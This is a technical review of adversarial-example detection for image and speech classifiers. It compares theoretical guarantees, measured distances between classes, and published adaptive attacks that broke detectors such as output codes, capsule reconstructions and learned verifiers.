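The correct rule always agrees with h on the training examples. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs, step 2 would find the correct rule, or another that disagrees with h at least as much, and the algorithm wouldn't stop. The algorithm rejects few unaltered inputs because they come from the same source as the training examples, which it never rejects.

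How safe they are depends on the VC dimension d of the set of rules. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs accepted with a wrong label and the share of unaltered inputs rejected are both at most

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

For d = 10, this bound is about 6 per cent with n = 100,000 examples and about 2 per cent with a million. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows h, the training data and the algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules the total of errors and rejections must be at least proportional to √(d/n), so in general no algorithm can improve on the guarantee by more than the logarithmic factor. Without an attacker, the error would shrink much faster, roughly in proportion to d/n.

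The system can reject any number of altered inputs, and may have to reject the whole batch if all of it is unlike the training data. The guarantee is also meaningless for large networks. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the formula exceeds 100 per cent once the VC dimension, d, is above about 1,500, and deep networks have far larger VC dimensions. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked a version of Rejectron on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its robust accuracy was 14.5 per cent with the best setting they found, under which it rejected nothing.

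They had more success combining a batch with Tramèr's second construction. Their system trains on both the labelled examples and the test inputs, then rejects any input too close to a change of label. It reached a robust accuracy of 73.9 per cent, the best result in their comparison. Removing rejection lowered this to 51.6 per cent, whereas leaving the test inputs out of the training lowered it only to 72.5 per cent. The system is harder to attack than a fixed network because it trains a new network for every batch, and the attacker has to guess what that network will be. This repeated training also requires a lot of computation.

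### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender who can't recognise an attack might still answer correctly. In their setup, a trainer publishes a model, an attacker who has seen it sends a batch of any inputs they choose, and a defender responds. All parties have limited computing time and a limited number of samples from the task. In defence by detection, the defender must flag the batch unless the published model answers nearly all the inputs correctly. In defence by mitigation, the defender may give new answers, for instance from a second model trained on fresh data, and must flag the batch unless nearly all of these answers are correct. In both cases, the defender may only rarely flag ordinary inputs.

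A classification task that allows detection of attacks also allows mitigation, and vice versa. A defender who can detect attacks can mitigate them by returning the published model's labels together with the flag. If the defender instead starts with a mitigation, they can detect attacks by comparing the mitigation's labels with the published model's and flagging the batch if many differ. Each input has only one right label, so the two must disagree wherever the mitigation is right and the published model is wrong. On ordinary inputs both are nearly always right, so they seldom disagree and false alarms are rare.

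Neither conversion requires a long search or reduces the size of the attacks that the defence can handle. Gluch and Goldwasser contrast this with Tramèr's inefficient construction. But their result doesn't make Tramèr's construction efficient, because a mitigating defender may still reject inputs, while Tramèr's classifier has to label every one. It remains an open question whether an efficient detector always leads to an efficient classifier that never rejects.

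The equivalence fails for generative tasks, in which a model produces text or other outputs and many answers may be valid. Two good models will usually answer the same question differently, so disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation works but detection is impossible, assuming that several cryptographic tools are secure. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to an input at level k is itself an input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K samples can only answer inputs up to a level roughly proportional to K. An attacker can therefore feed each of the model's answers back to it as the next input, and after about √K rounds the input is too hard for the model.

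Half of the task's inputs are encrypted, which hides their level. The defender can't tell the attacker's hard question from an ordinary encrypted one, even with far more samples than the trainer had. But the encryption allows calculations on the hidden data, so a defender with about √K fresh samples, where K is the number the trainer used, can compute a valid answer. If the trainer used a million samples, the defender needs on the order of a thousand fresh ones.

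## Whether real classes are far enough apart for the guarantee to apply

Tramèr's theorems compare detectors with classifiers but don't establish how robust either can be on real images. The label check has a detection radius of 2(r₀ − r), which is positive only if clean signals of different classes are more than 2r apart, where r is the amount of noise the detector tolerates. The check also needs a way to compute how far an input is from a class.

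### Measured distances between classes

Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the l-infinity norm. The table gives the smallest distances, next to the perturbation size that researchers usually test. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the value that r must stay below for the detection radius to cover the usual perturbation, assuming that each class consists only of its training images.

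| Data | Usual perturbation | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Limit on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.09 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.03 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

The smallest distance between training images is 3 to 7 times the usual perturbation on the first three datasets and 36 times on Restricted ImageNet. SVHN leaves the least room for noise, about eight brightness levels out of 255.

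*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) presents these measurements as a general property of real-world image datasets. It also gives a ratio between 3 and 7 for half the distance between classes, but that range was measured for the whole distance. The ratio for half the distance is only about 1.5 to 3.7.

We can learn little from the measurements about the Iowa group's own version of the guarantee, which uses the l2 norm. An l2 distance is never smaller than the l-infinity distance, so CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart in l2. But a perturbation that changes every value by 0.031 has an l2 size of about 1.7, well above that lower bound. The table therefore supports the guarantee only for a detector that uses l-infinity throughout.

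### Why samples overstate the separation

Adding images to a collection can reduce the smallest distance between its classes but never increase it. The table shows this effect on all four datasets. The smallest distance is larger for pairs of test and training images than for pairs of training images, of which there are more. The true distance between two classes is the minimum over every image that could occur, so a sample can only match or overstate it.

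Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't imply perfect robustness on the underlying distribution. They argue that near-identical images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

Their own control experiment weakens this argument. They gave every image a random label and measured the distances again:

| Data | Smallest distance between training images, true labels | The same, random labels | Average distance from a test image to the nearest training image with another label, true labels | The same, random labels |
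|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.274 | 0.271 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.483 |

Randomly labelled classes all contain the same mixture of images, so they aren't really separated. Yet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 the smallest distances between them are still more than twice the usual perturbation size, which is the same test the true classes passed. This happens because the datasets sample images so sparsely that hardly any two are close, whatever they show. The true labels do give larger minimum distances, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the separation would remain with many more images.

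The averages point to a bigger problem for a detector that uses the training images as its class sets. With ten random labels, about nine in ten of the other images have a different label, so the nearest image with a different label is usually the nearest image of any kind. On CIFAR-10, a test image is therefore about 0.47 from its nearest neighbour on average, and the nearest member of its own class can't be any closer. The detector would need an r of about 0.47 to accept even a typical unaltered image, but the guarantee requires an r below 0.09. The other three datasets have the same problem, so a detector needs a model that fills in the space between the examples.

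Yang and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty with their classifiers. When they included the test images in training, a network reached 99.99 per cent robust accuracy on those CIFAR-10 images. Their best network trained without the test images reached 52.3 per cent. Separation makes a robust classifier possible, but the classifier still has to learn where the classes lie between the training examples.

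### Duplicates, wrong labels and ambiguous images

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 examples because one picture appeared twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5, and another image had a clearly wrong label. In Restricted ImageNet, three pictures appeared twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two others were very noisy.

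If one image appears twice with different labels, the minimum distance between classes falls to zero, so no single guarantee can cover all inputs. The limit for each input, D − r, changes only for images near the duplicate. A wrong label in the detector's own data does more direct harm, because if a 5 is stored as a 1, the detector will accept the label "1" for any 5 within r of that image.

Deleting such errors is reasonable, but deleting ambiguous images is not, because people will keep writing digits halfway between a 4 and a 9. If the class sets include these digits, the sets nearly touch and r₀ is close to zero. If the designer leaves them out of both sets, the classes stay apart but the detector rejects every such digit. Rejection may be the best response if a person can look at the image. Yang and colleagues note that standard datasets are quite clean and contain few dogs that look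 like cats, and warn that curated benchmarks may create "a false sense of security".

### The lowest possible error

The minimum distance depends on a single pair of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead calculate how many errors the close pairs force on any classifier. If two images from different classes are at most 2β apart, an attacker with a budget of β can move both to the midpoint. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so it must be wrong for one of the two images. For two classes, the calculation has three steps:

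1. Take k images from each class.
2. Link every pair of images from different classes that are at most 2β apart.
3. Find the largest set of links in which no image appears twice.

If this set has m links, every classifier fails on at least m of the 2k images, and some classifier fails on exactly m. For example, with 2,000 images per class and 200 links, the error rate is at least 5 per cent. One wrongly labelled image can change this figure by only 0.025 percentage points, but it could reduce the minimum distance to zero.

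The same bound holds for a detector at twice the perturbation size, because a detector can reject the midpoint between the two images and the attacker then has to move one image all the way to the other. If the detector accepts both unaltered images with their correct labels, it will accept the moved image with the wrong label.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, with 2,000 training images per class. In the l-infinity norm, the lowest possible error was almost always zero until the perturbation size β reached 0.5. An attacker can then turn every image uniformly grey, which raises the lowest possible error to 50 per cent.

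In the l2 norm, adversarial training stopped working for budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet it takes a much larger budget to force 50 per cent errors on CIFAR-10 than on the other two, so its classes are better separated. The trained networks also made more errors than the bound requires, and this gap grew with the budget. The distance between the images therefore doesn't explain why networks do so badly on CIFAR-10.

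These bounds also depend on the sample, because a small sample misses many close pairs and so tends to underestimate the lowest possible error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also derives bounds from the geometry of the classes. The geometric bounds can apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs, whereas earlier theories derived vulnerability from those errors.

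Images from three or more classes may be able to reach the same point, where at most one label is right. Several groups extended the bound on the error rate to more than two classes in 2023 and 2024. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended it to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training and which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

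García Trillos and García Trillos calculated bounds for 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. With four equally common classes, no attacker can force an error rate above 75 per cent, because random guessing achieves that. The corresponding limit for cross-entropy is ln 4, about 1.39. To save computation, they considered only groups of two or three classes at a time. The bounds are still valid, and allowing three classes instead of two made little difference for small perturbations. But 50 images per digit are far too few to estimate how close images of different digits can come to each other.

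### Errors in the search

Even if the classes are far apart, the detector has to calculate the distance from the input to the class set. Yi and colleagues do this by searching each generator's pictures for the one closest to the input. This search is non-convex, so a method that reduces the mismatch step by step may stop at a picture that is not the closest.

The search can overstate the distance from an unaltered input to its own class, either because it stopped early or because the generator can't produce the nearest clean signal. This causes false alarms. Let η be the largest such overstatement. The search can also understate an input's distance to a class, because the generator may produce pictures that aren't real members of it, and this causes missed attacks. Let κ be the greatest distance between any picture the generator can produce and the nearest real member of the class.

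An unaltered input within r of its class can then have a score as high as r + η. Raising the threshold to r + η avoids the false alarms but shrinks the detection radius by η.

Under a wrong label, the score can be lower than the true distance by up to κ. With the higher threshold, the triangle inequality gives a detection radius of

2(r₀ − r) − η − κ.

With class sets 20 apart and r = 1, the radius is 18 for an exact search. It falls to 11 if η = 3 and κ = 4. If the generator for the digit 8 can produce a perfect 3, κ is at least 2r₀ and the guarantee no longer holds.

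A longer search can reduce η but not κ. It may even lead to more missed attacks, because it is more likely to find the pictures that the generator shouldn't be able to produce. This weakness may not show up in tests with a short search, such as the Iowa tests, which stopped each search after 2,500 steps. The penalty that keeps the search near typical pictures limits κ but increases η.

When the detector accepts an input, a person can check the evidence by looking at whether the matching picture really shows an 8. A rejection comes with no such evidence, because the search may have missed a better match.

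### Setting the threshold

A designer can set r from unaltered images that the generator didn't see in training. The detector scores each image under its correct label, and the designer chooses a threshold that few scores exceed. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n scores, a new image from the same source exceeds it with probability k/(n + 1), ignoring ties. With 90 images per digit, as in the Iowa test, the lowest possible false-alarm rate is 1 in 91, or 1.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent needs 999 images. This method requires no model of the noise, but a new camera or an unfamiliar style of handwriting can raise the false-alarm rate.

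Classes may also need different thresholds. Yi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.14 for their pixel predictors for both class 1 and class 2, but the class 2 predictor raised eight times as many false alarms.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that the threshold leaves room for a guarantee. The Iowa generators rejected images with a mean squared error above 0.30, measured after rescaling each image's pixels to a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of MNIST pixels is about 0.308, so on the original scale the threshold is an l2 distance of roughly

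0.308 × √(784 × 0.30) = 4.7.

The detection radius is positive only if images of different digits are more than 9.4 apart. But according to Tramèr, the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another digit is less than 8.9, and the smallest distance must be lower. So the detector that missed only three of 900 attacks has no guarantee that covers all inputs. For individual images, the limit D − r can still be positive, but it averages at most about 4.2. The detector's good results are therefore evidence about the attacks tested and don't follow from the theorem.

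### Whether l2 is the right distance

Two images of the same class can be farther apart in l2 distance than two images of different classes. Moving a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel on a black background changes 40 pixels completely, which is an l2 distance of √40 ≈ 6.3. Closing two gaps of five pixels each, which could turn a 3 into an 8, is a distance of only √10 ≈ 3.2. The l-infinity norm doesn't distinguish the two changes, since both have size 1.

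This matters less than it might seem, because the detector measures the distance to the nearest member of a class, not to a fixed template. If the class set for 3 includes shifted 3s, a shifted 3 is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r₀ from every 8. An attacker could apply any shift included in the class set and then add a perturbation w, and detection would still be certain for ‖w‖ < 2(r₀ − r), so the guarantee covers some changes that are very large in l2.

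However, the generator has to be able to draw all these versions, and adding them to the classes can't increase the distance between classes but can reduce it. If the classes include every rotation, an upside-down 6 is also a 9 and r₀ is practically zero, so the designer has to decide which shifts and rotations to allow. Yang and colleagues measured distances between the images as stored, so allowing shifts and rotations could reduce those distances.

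The choice of norm still matters for the noise and for w. The l2 norm suits random noise, whose total length varies little between images. The l-infinity norm suits an attacker who can change each pixel only by a limited amount, but with it, one dead camera pixel could cause a false alarm. Yang and colleagues concede that perturbations limited by such norms are only a small part of the possible attacks.

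A designer could instead measure the distance between the features a neural network computes from two images, which may better match what people see. The proof would still work, because this distance also obeys the triangle inequality. But the guarantee would cover only perturbations that change the features slightly, and an attacker can often change the features a lot with very small changes to the pixels.

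## Whether the detectors hold against an attacker who knows them

Most working detectors have no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them comes from tests and is only as strong as the attacks those tests include.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

An attack aimed only at the classifier looks for any nearby input that the classifier mislabels. Many such inputs usually exist, and the ones a standard attack finds often share another unusual property. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the PGD attack makes a network abnormally confident in the wrong label. Methods that look for the smallest perturbation leave the image abnormally close to the point where the label changes. A detector can recognise either property, but an attacker who knows the detector can choose an altered image that has neither.

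*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes a detector that used principal component analysis to identify attacked MNIST images, which contained far more of the rarest patterns of variation than real digits did. The difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always 0 in MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of a blank frame. Standard attacks brighten these pixels slightly. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, and attacked ones showed no such difference.

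*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that tests against attackers who ignore the defence are "of very limited utility", although a detector that fails such a test is useless.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows how the defender trained it but not its parameters, and the third knows everything.

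Even against the first attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their papers had suggested, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. For example, a detector network that takes the outputs of the classifier's inner layers as input caught 99 per cent of simple attacks but only 81 per cent of the stronger ones, with a false alarm rate of 28 per cent.

The fully informed attacker defeated all ten. The table shows, for five of them, how much the detector increased the average l2 size of a successful perturbation:

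| What the detector uses | Data | Size without detector | Size with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra output class for attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A separate network trained on attacked images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A network that reads the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Similarity to the features of training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off at random | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

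The detector based on feature similarity did nothing on CIFAR-10, where 80 per cent of attacked images looked more typical of their new class than the original images did of their own class. The random detector was the only one Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. To evade it on CIFAR-10, attackers had to make changes about five times larger, but people still couldn't see them.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret hardly helped. Attackers who trained their own copy of the extra-class detector on different images fooled the original 98 per cent of the time. Their perturbations were only 4 per cent larger than those needed to fool an undefended network in the same way.

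### What a sound test requires

An informed attack may fail because it is poorly designed rather than because the detector is good. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on the random detector was poorly designed, and the detector caught 60 per cent of the altered images. After they changed the quantity that the attack tried to minimise, 98 per cent evaded the detector.

Most attacks improve an objective step by step by following its gradient, which measures how each pixel affects it. If the gradient is useless, for instance because of rounding errors, the search fails even though successful attacks exist nearby, a problem called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues add that the objective itself may be wrong, so that even a perfect search would not find an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

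*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the attacker to design the attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again. The paper also suggests trying several attacks and counting the most successful for each image, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

Several signs reveal that an attack isn't working properly:

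- It sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation, although the attacker could then replace the whole image.
- It does no better than an attack that ignores the detector.
- More steps or new random starting points make it much more successful, so the search had stopped too early.
- A simpler attack beats it.

A test should also use harder data than MNIST and report false alarms together with missed attacks. Carlini and Wagner recommend giving the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

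By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some test against an informed attacker. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. The original developers of twelve confirmed the results. The new attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers, but Tramèr and colleagues had to tailor each one to its defence. AutoAttack, a standard collection of automated attacks, had only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely.

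### Output codes

One of the thirteen was Verma and Swami's ensemble with output codes. They reported 57 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, and nearly 40 per cent under changes of up to 0.5. But changes that large can turn every image the same grey, which limits accuracy on ten equally common classes to 10 per cent. Their attack had therefore missed many successful perturbations.

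The code's apparent robustness came from the way the program calculated class probabilities. It applied logarithms and exponentials one after another, which magnified rounding errors and spoiled the gradient, making the score hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues left out the unstable steps and used an objective that was easier to optimise, which brought accuracy below 20 per cent. Accuracy fell below 5 per cent when they targeted every wrong label from several starting points.

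Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, tested the codes under more favorable conditions, using a separate network for every bit. They also gave the attacker the harder task of obtaining a particular wrong label. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at the highest search effort. The last column compares the l2 sizes of the perturbations, calculated from the average image quality they report.

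| Data | Output code | One-hot labels | Size for the code, relative to one-hot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 93.3 | 81.5 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6 | 100 | 1.2 |
| MNIST | 72.3 | 78 | 1.4 |

The codes made attacks somewhat harder, but much less so than earlier tests had suggested. Verma and Swami had reported that Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack succeeded on only 29 per cent of CIFAR-10 images when the model used a code, compared with 100 per cent without one.

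Shared features, which can make many bits fail together, don't fully explain this result. Zhang and colleagues found that an attack could change one bit while leaving the others almost unchanged, so the bits were largely separate. But a small perturbation could flip each one, and the size of the combined perturbation grows more slowly than the number of bits. Even if eight equally robust bits respond to perpendicular directions, flipping them all takes only √8, or about 2.8, times the l2 size needed to flip one.

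Rejecting doubtful outputs may not help much either. Zhang and colleagues also produced attacked images whose wrong labels had probabilities as high as those of the labels on unaltered images. Under Verma and Swami's formula, a probability near 1 means that the output almost exactly matches the wrong class's codeword, so even a detector that accepts only exact codewords would accept it. Görnhardt and colleagues' 2026 Hadamard detector may have the same weakness, since they tested no attack designed to keep the bits consistent.

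### Checks on speech and on generated images

Another of the thirteen defences, designed for speech recognition, transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. A mismatch suggests an attack. Its original evaluation included attackers who knew the defence, but some of their attacks failed even with no limit on the perturbation.

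Tramèr and colleagues made the recogniser output their chosen sentence and passed the check every time. The median l-infinity size of the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 sound levels. The check treats the two transcripts as separate evidence, but the same network produces both from the same sound, so an attacker who controls one can control the other with a slightly larger perturbation. The Iowa group's speech detector compares sounds rather than transcripts, so this result doesn't show that it would fail too.

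The generative classifier among the thirteen resembles analysis by synthesis, but it still uses its encoder when it labels an image and has a second decoder that rebuilds the label. The class score combines four terms, including the reconstruction error. Tramèr and colleagues found that only the term for the rebuilt label differed much between classes, so they could ignore the reconstruction error. Their attack reduced accuracy to below 5 per cent on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. An additional detector that rejects unusual class probabilities caught only 20 per cent of these attacks on MNIST and 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks weren't designed to evade it.

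A second attack fooled both the classifier and the detector every time on the CIFAR-10 version, which reconstructs features computed by an ordinary network instead of pixels. An attacker can give an image nearly the same features as a real picture of another class, and the system then treats it like that picture. The Iowa group's first theorem describes this weakness, and a check that uses only compressed features shares it. Tramèr and colleagues leave open what the result means for Schott and colleagues' classifier, which reconstructs pixels and replaces the encoder with a search.

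One defence that partly held has a separate detector for each class, trained on attacked images to reject members of the other classes. An ordinary classifier picks the label, and the detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The original attack targeted the detectors of all the wrong classes, although it only had to fool one. A more focused attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30 to 11 per cent, with 5 per cent false alarms. The accuracy of a version that uses the detectors themselves to choose the label fell from 55 to 37 per cent, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. More steps and starting points reduced accuracy by only about one further percentage point, so the remaining robustness is probably real.

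### Capsule reconstructions

Qin and colleagues tested their capsule detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to get both a wrong label and a close reconstruction. This attacker produced images that the detector missed, but changed the label less often than attackers who ignored the detector. Frosst and colleagues had also found, with their earlier version, that it was often impossible to get the desired wrong label when they put enough weight on avoiding detection.

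Qin and colleagues also found that the attack's success depended on how similar the original digit was to the target. Some of the images that passed the detector had come to look like the target digit. These count as failures of the attack rather than of the detector, since a person might have given them the same label.

A later attack on capsule networks made the method look weaker. In these networks, the early capsules vote for the classes, and the network adjusts the weight of each vote over several rounds. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021), in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, suspected that these rounds were obscuring the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack on the final output reduced accuracy to 17.3 per cent for the capsule network and to zero for a comparable ordinary network. Attacking the votes directly reduced the capsule network's accuracy to 4.83 per cent. Gu and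 colleagues also evaded the detector by combining this attack with an objective that favoured a close reconstruction.

Part of the capsule network's resistance therefore came from an objective that was hard to optimise. The attacker can also influence the values used to produce the reconstruction, so the reconstructed image can resemble the altered input instead of revealing that the label is wrong.

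### Why the Iowa theorem still holds

None of these attacks contradicts the theorem of Yi and colleagues, because the theorem assumes an exact class set and existing detectors use a learned substitute.

Let D again be the distance from the original input to the nearest clean signal of the wrong class, and r the threshold. Suppose that a perturbation w smaller than D − r gets past a detector that compares the input with a reconstruction. By the triangle inequality, the reconstruction is then at least

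D − ‖w‖ − r

from every real member of the class it is supposed to show. With D = 20, r = 1 and a perturbation of size 1, that distance is at least 18. The successful attack has exposed an error in the generator, which drew something that doesn't belong to the class.

An attack can also succeed by using a perturbation larger than D − r, which the theorem does not rule out. Some of Qin and colleagues' undetected images may be examples, since they had started to look like the target digit.

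The evaluations from 2017 to 2021 did not include the Iowa group's detectors. An attacker has less direct control over the version with one generator per digit than over a capsule network, because that version searches for a matching picture instead of using the classifier's values. But the attacker could still look for altered images that the wrong generator can reproduce, and the published tests don't show how often such images exist.

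### A verifier trained on informed attacks

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, described a detector that learns from attacks aimed at itself. Like the label check, it asks whether the input supports the label that the classifier chose. It uses a second neural network, called the verifier, in place of a generator. Training takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and leave it unchanged from then on. For each class, find up to 256 values inside the network that best distinguish real members from attacked images with that label. The typical values for real members are the class's "activation signature".
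2. Copy the classifier to make the verifier.
3. Alter training images by up to 8/255 per pixel value so that the classifier gives a chosen wrong label, the verifier has trouble recognising the right one, and the internal values resemble the signature of the wrong class.
4. Train the verifier to give these images their original labels, while keeping its outputs on unaltered images close to the classifier's.

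Steps 3 and 4 alternate throughout training, so the attacks adapt as the verifier changes. The signatures are not needed after training. The consistency score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. Each label has its own threshold, set to reject about 5 per cent of unaltered images.

The verifier is in effect an adversarially trained classifier that checks an ordinary one. It catches an attack only if it is harder to fool than the one it checks, which is consistent with Tramèr's theorem that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

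Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the detector on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs in ten classes. All their attackers knew the detector. For attacks that fooled the classifier, the table gives the percentage that the detector accepted, averaged over three training runs. The false alarm rate was between 5.1 and 5.6 per cent.

| Informed attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
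| PGD, the method used in training | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| APGD, a variant of PGD | 57.5 | 56.8 | 51.2 |
| AutoAttack, refined with PGD | 57.1 | 56.0 | 51.3 |
| An l2 attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner | 95.6 | 94.5 | 37.6 |

Four simpler detectors, based on the classifier's confidence or internal values, accepted 97 to 100 per cent of the PGD attacks aimed at them. The verifier is clearly better, but it still misses more than half of the attacks in the first three rows.

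Training on attacks accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the verifier accepted 53.8 per cent of PGD attacks with this training and 99.8 per cent without it. The signatures made detection slightly worse. The full version accepted 57.2 per cent of the attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.1 per cent for a verifier trained without signatures, but it labelled unaltered images more accurately.

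The high figures for the l2 attack partly reflect a larger budget. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by 8/255 gives an l2 size of 1.74, but the l2 attacker was allowed up to 3.0. If the STL-10 images were kept at their normal 96 × 96 pixels, the same change would have an l2 size of 5.2, and the l2 budget would be the smaller of the two. This may explain why the detector did better on STL-10.

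These tests are much stronger than most earlier ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked every detector directly, checked the size of each perturbation and published their code. At least 96.4 per cent of the attacks fooled the classifier, so weak attacks on the classifier don't explain the results.

These results probably still understate what an attacker can do. The three l-infinity attacks all rely on PGD or a close variant, so their nearly identical results are weaker evidence than three independent tests would be. Tramèr and colleagues had criticised another defence for testing against several similar attacks. Each attack also aimed at one wrong label chosen in advance, whereas an attacker who accepts any wrong label can try all nine and keep the best result. Trying every wrong label was part of the attack that reduced the 2020 class detectors from 30 to 11 per cent, and those detectors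 work much like the verifier.

Even if the figures are accurate, the verifier stops only about 43 per cent of l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. The best classifier that Palumbo and colleagues cite labels 66.6 per cent of images correctly under attacks of the same size. The verifier's advantage is that the system keeps the ordinary classifier's 93 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, apart from false alarms.

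### A statistical test for batches

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests images in batches rather than one at a time. Its detector compares the features of each incoming batch in the classifier's last hidden layer with those of a collection of unaltered images. It measures whether the features are more or less spread out than usual, and whether they change differently when it adds random noise to the images.

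The detector decides whether a difference is large enough for an alarm by pooling the two groups of images and repeatedly splitting them at random. It raises an alarm if the real difference exceeds 95 per cent of the differences between these random groups. If the batch is unaltered and comes from the same source as the collection, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This guarantee doesn't limit how often the detector misses attacks by someone who knows how it works.

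Zhou and colleagues tested a detector on batches of CIFAR-10 images attacked with changes of up to 4/255. With ten images per batch, it caught every batch when the attacker ignored the detector and 81.8 per cent when the attacker tried to evade it. Against the evasive attacker, it caught 99.8 per cent of batches of 20 images and every batch of 30 or more.

Each measurement was much weaker alone. With ten images, an informed attacker reduced the detection rate of the spread measurement from 100 to 18.6 per cent, and that of the noise measurement from 48.6 to 38.8 per cent. The combination may be more robust because the attacker must satisfy two conditions at once. But combined objectives are harder to optimise, and Zhou and colleagues' attack may not be the strongest possible. One of the thirteen defences of 2020 also relied on attacked images being unusually sensitive to noise. Its reported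 detection rate was 71.4 per cent, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced to zero.

An attacker can also hide a few altered images among many genuine ones. When the attacker altered only 10 of the 50 images in a batch, the detector raised an alarm for 35 per cent of batches, even though the attacker didn't try to evade it. A batch test is therefore better for detecting a sustained attack than for protecting single decisions. An alarm doesn't show which images the attacker changed, and a harmless change in the source of the images can also set it off.
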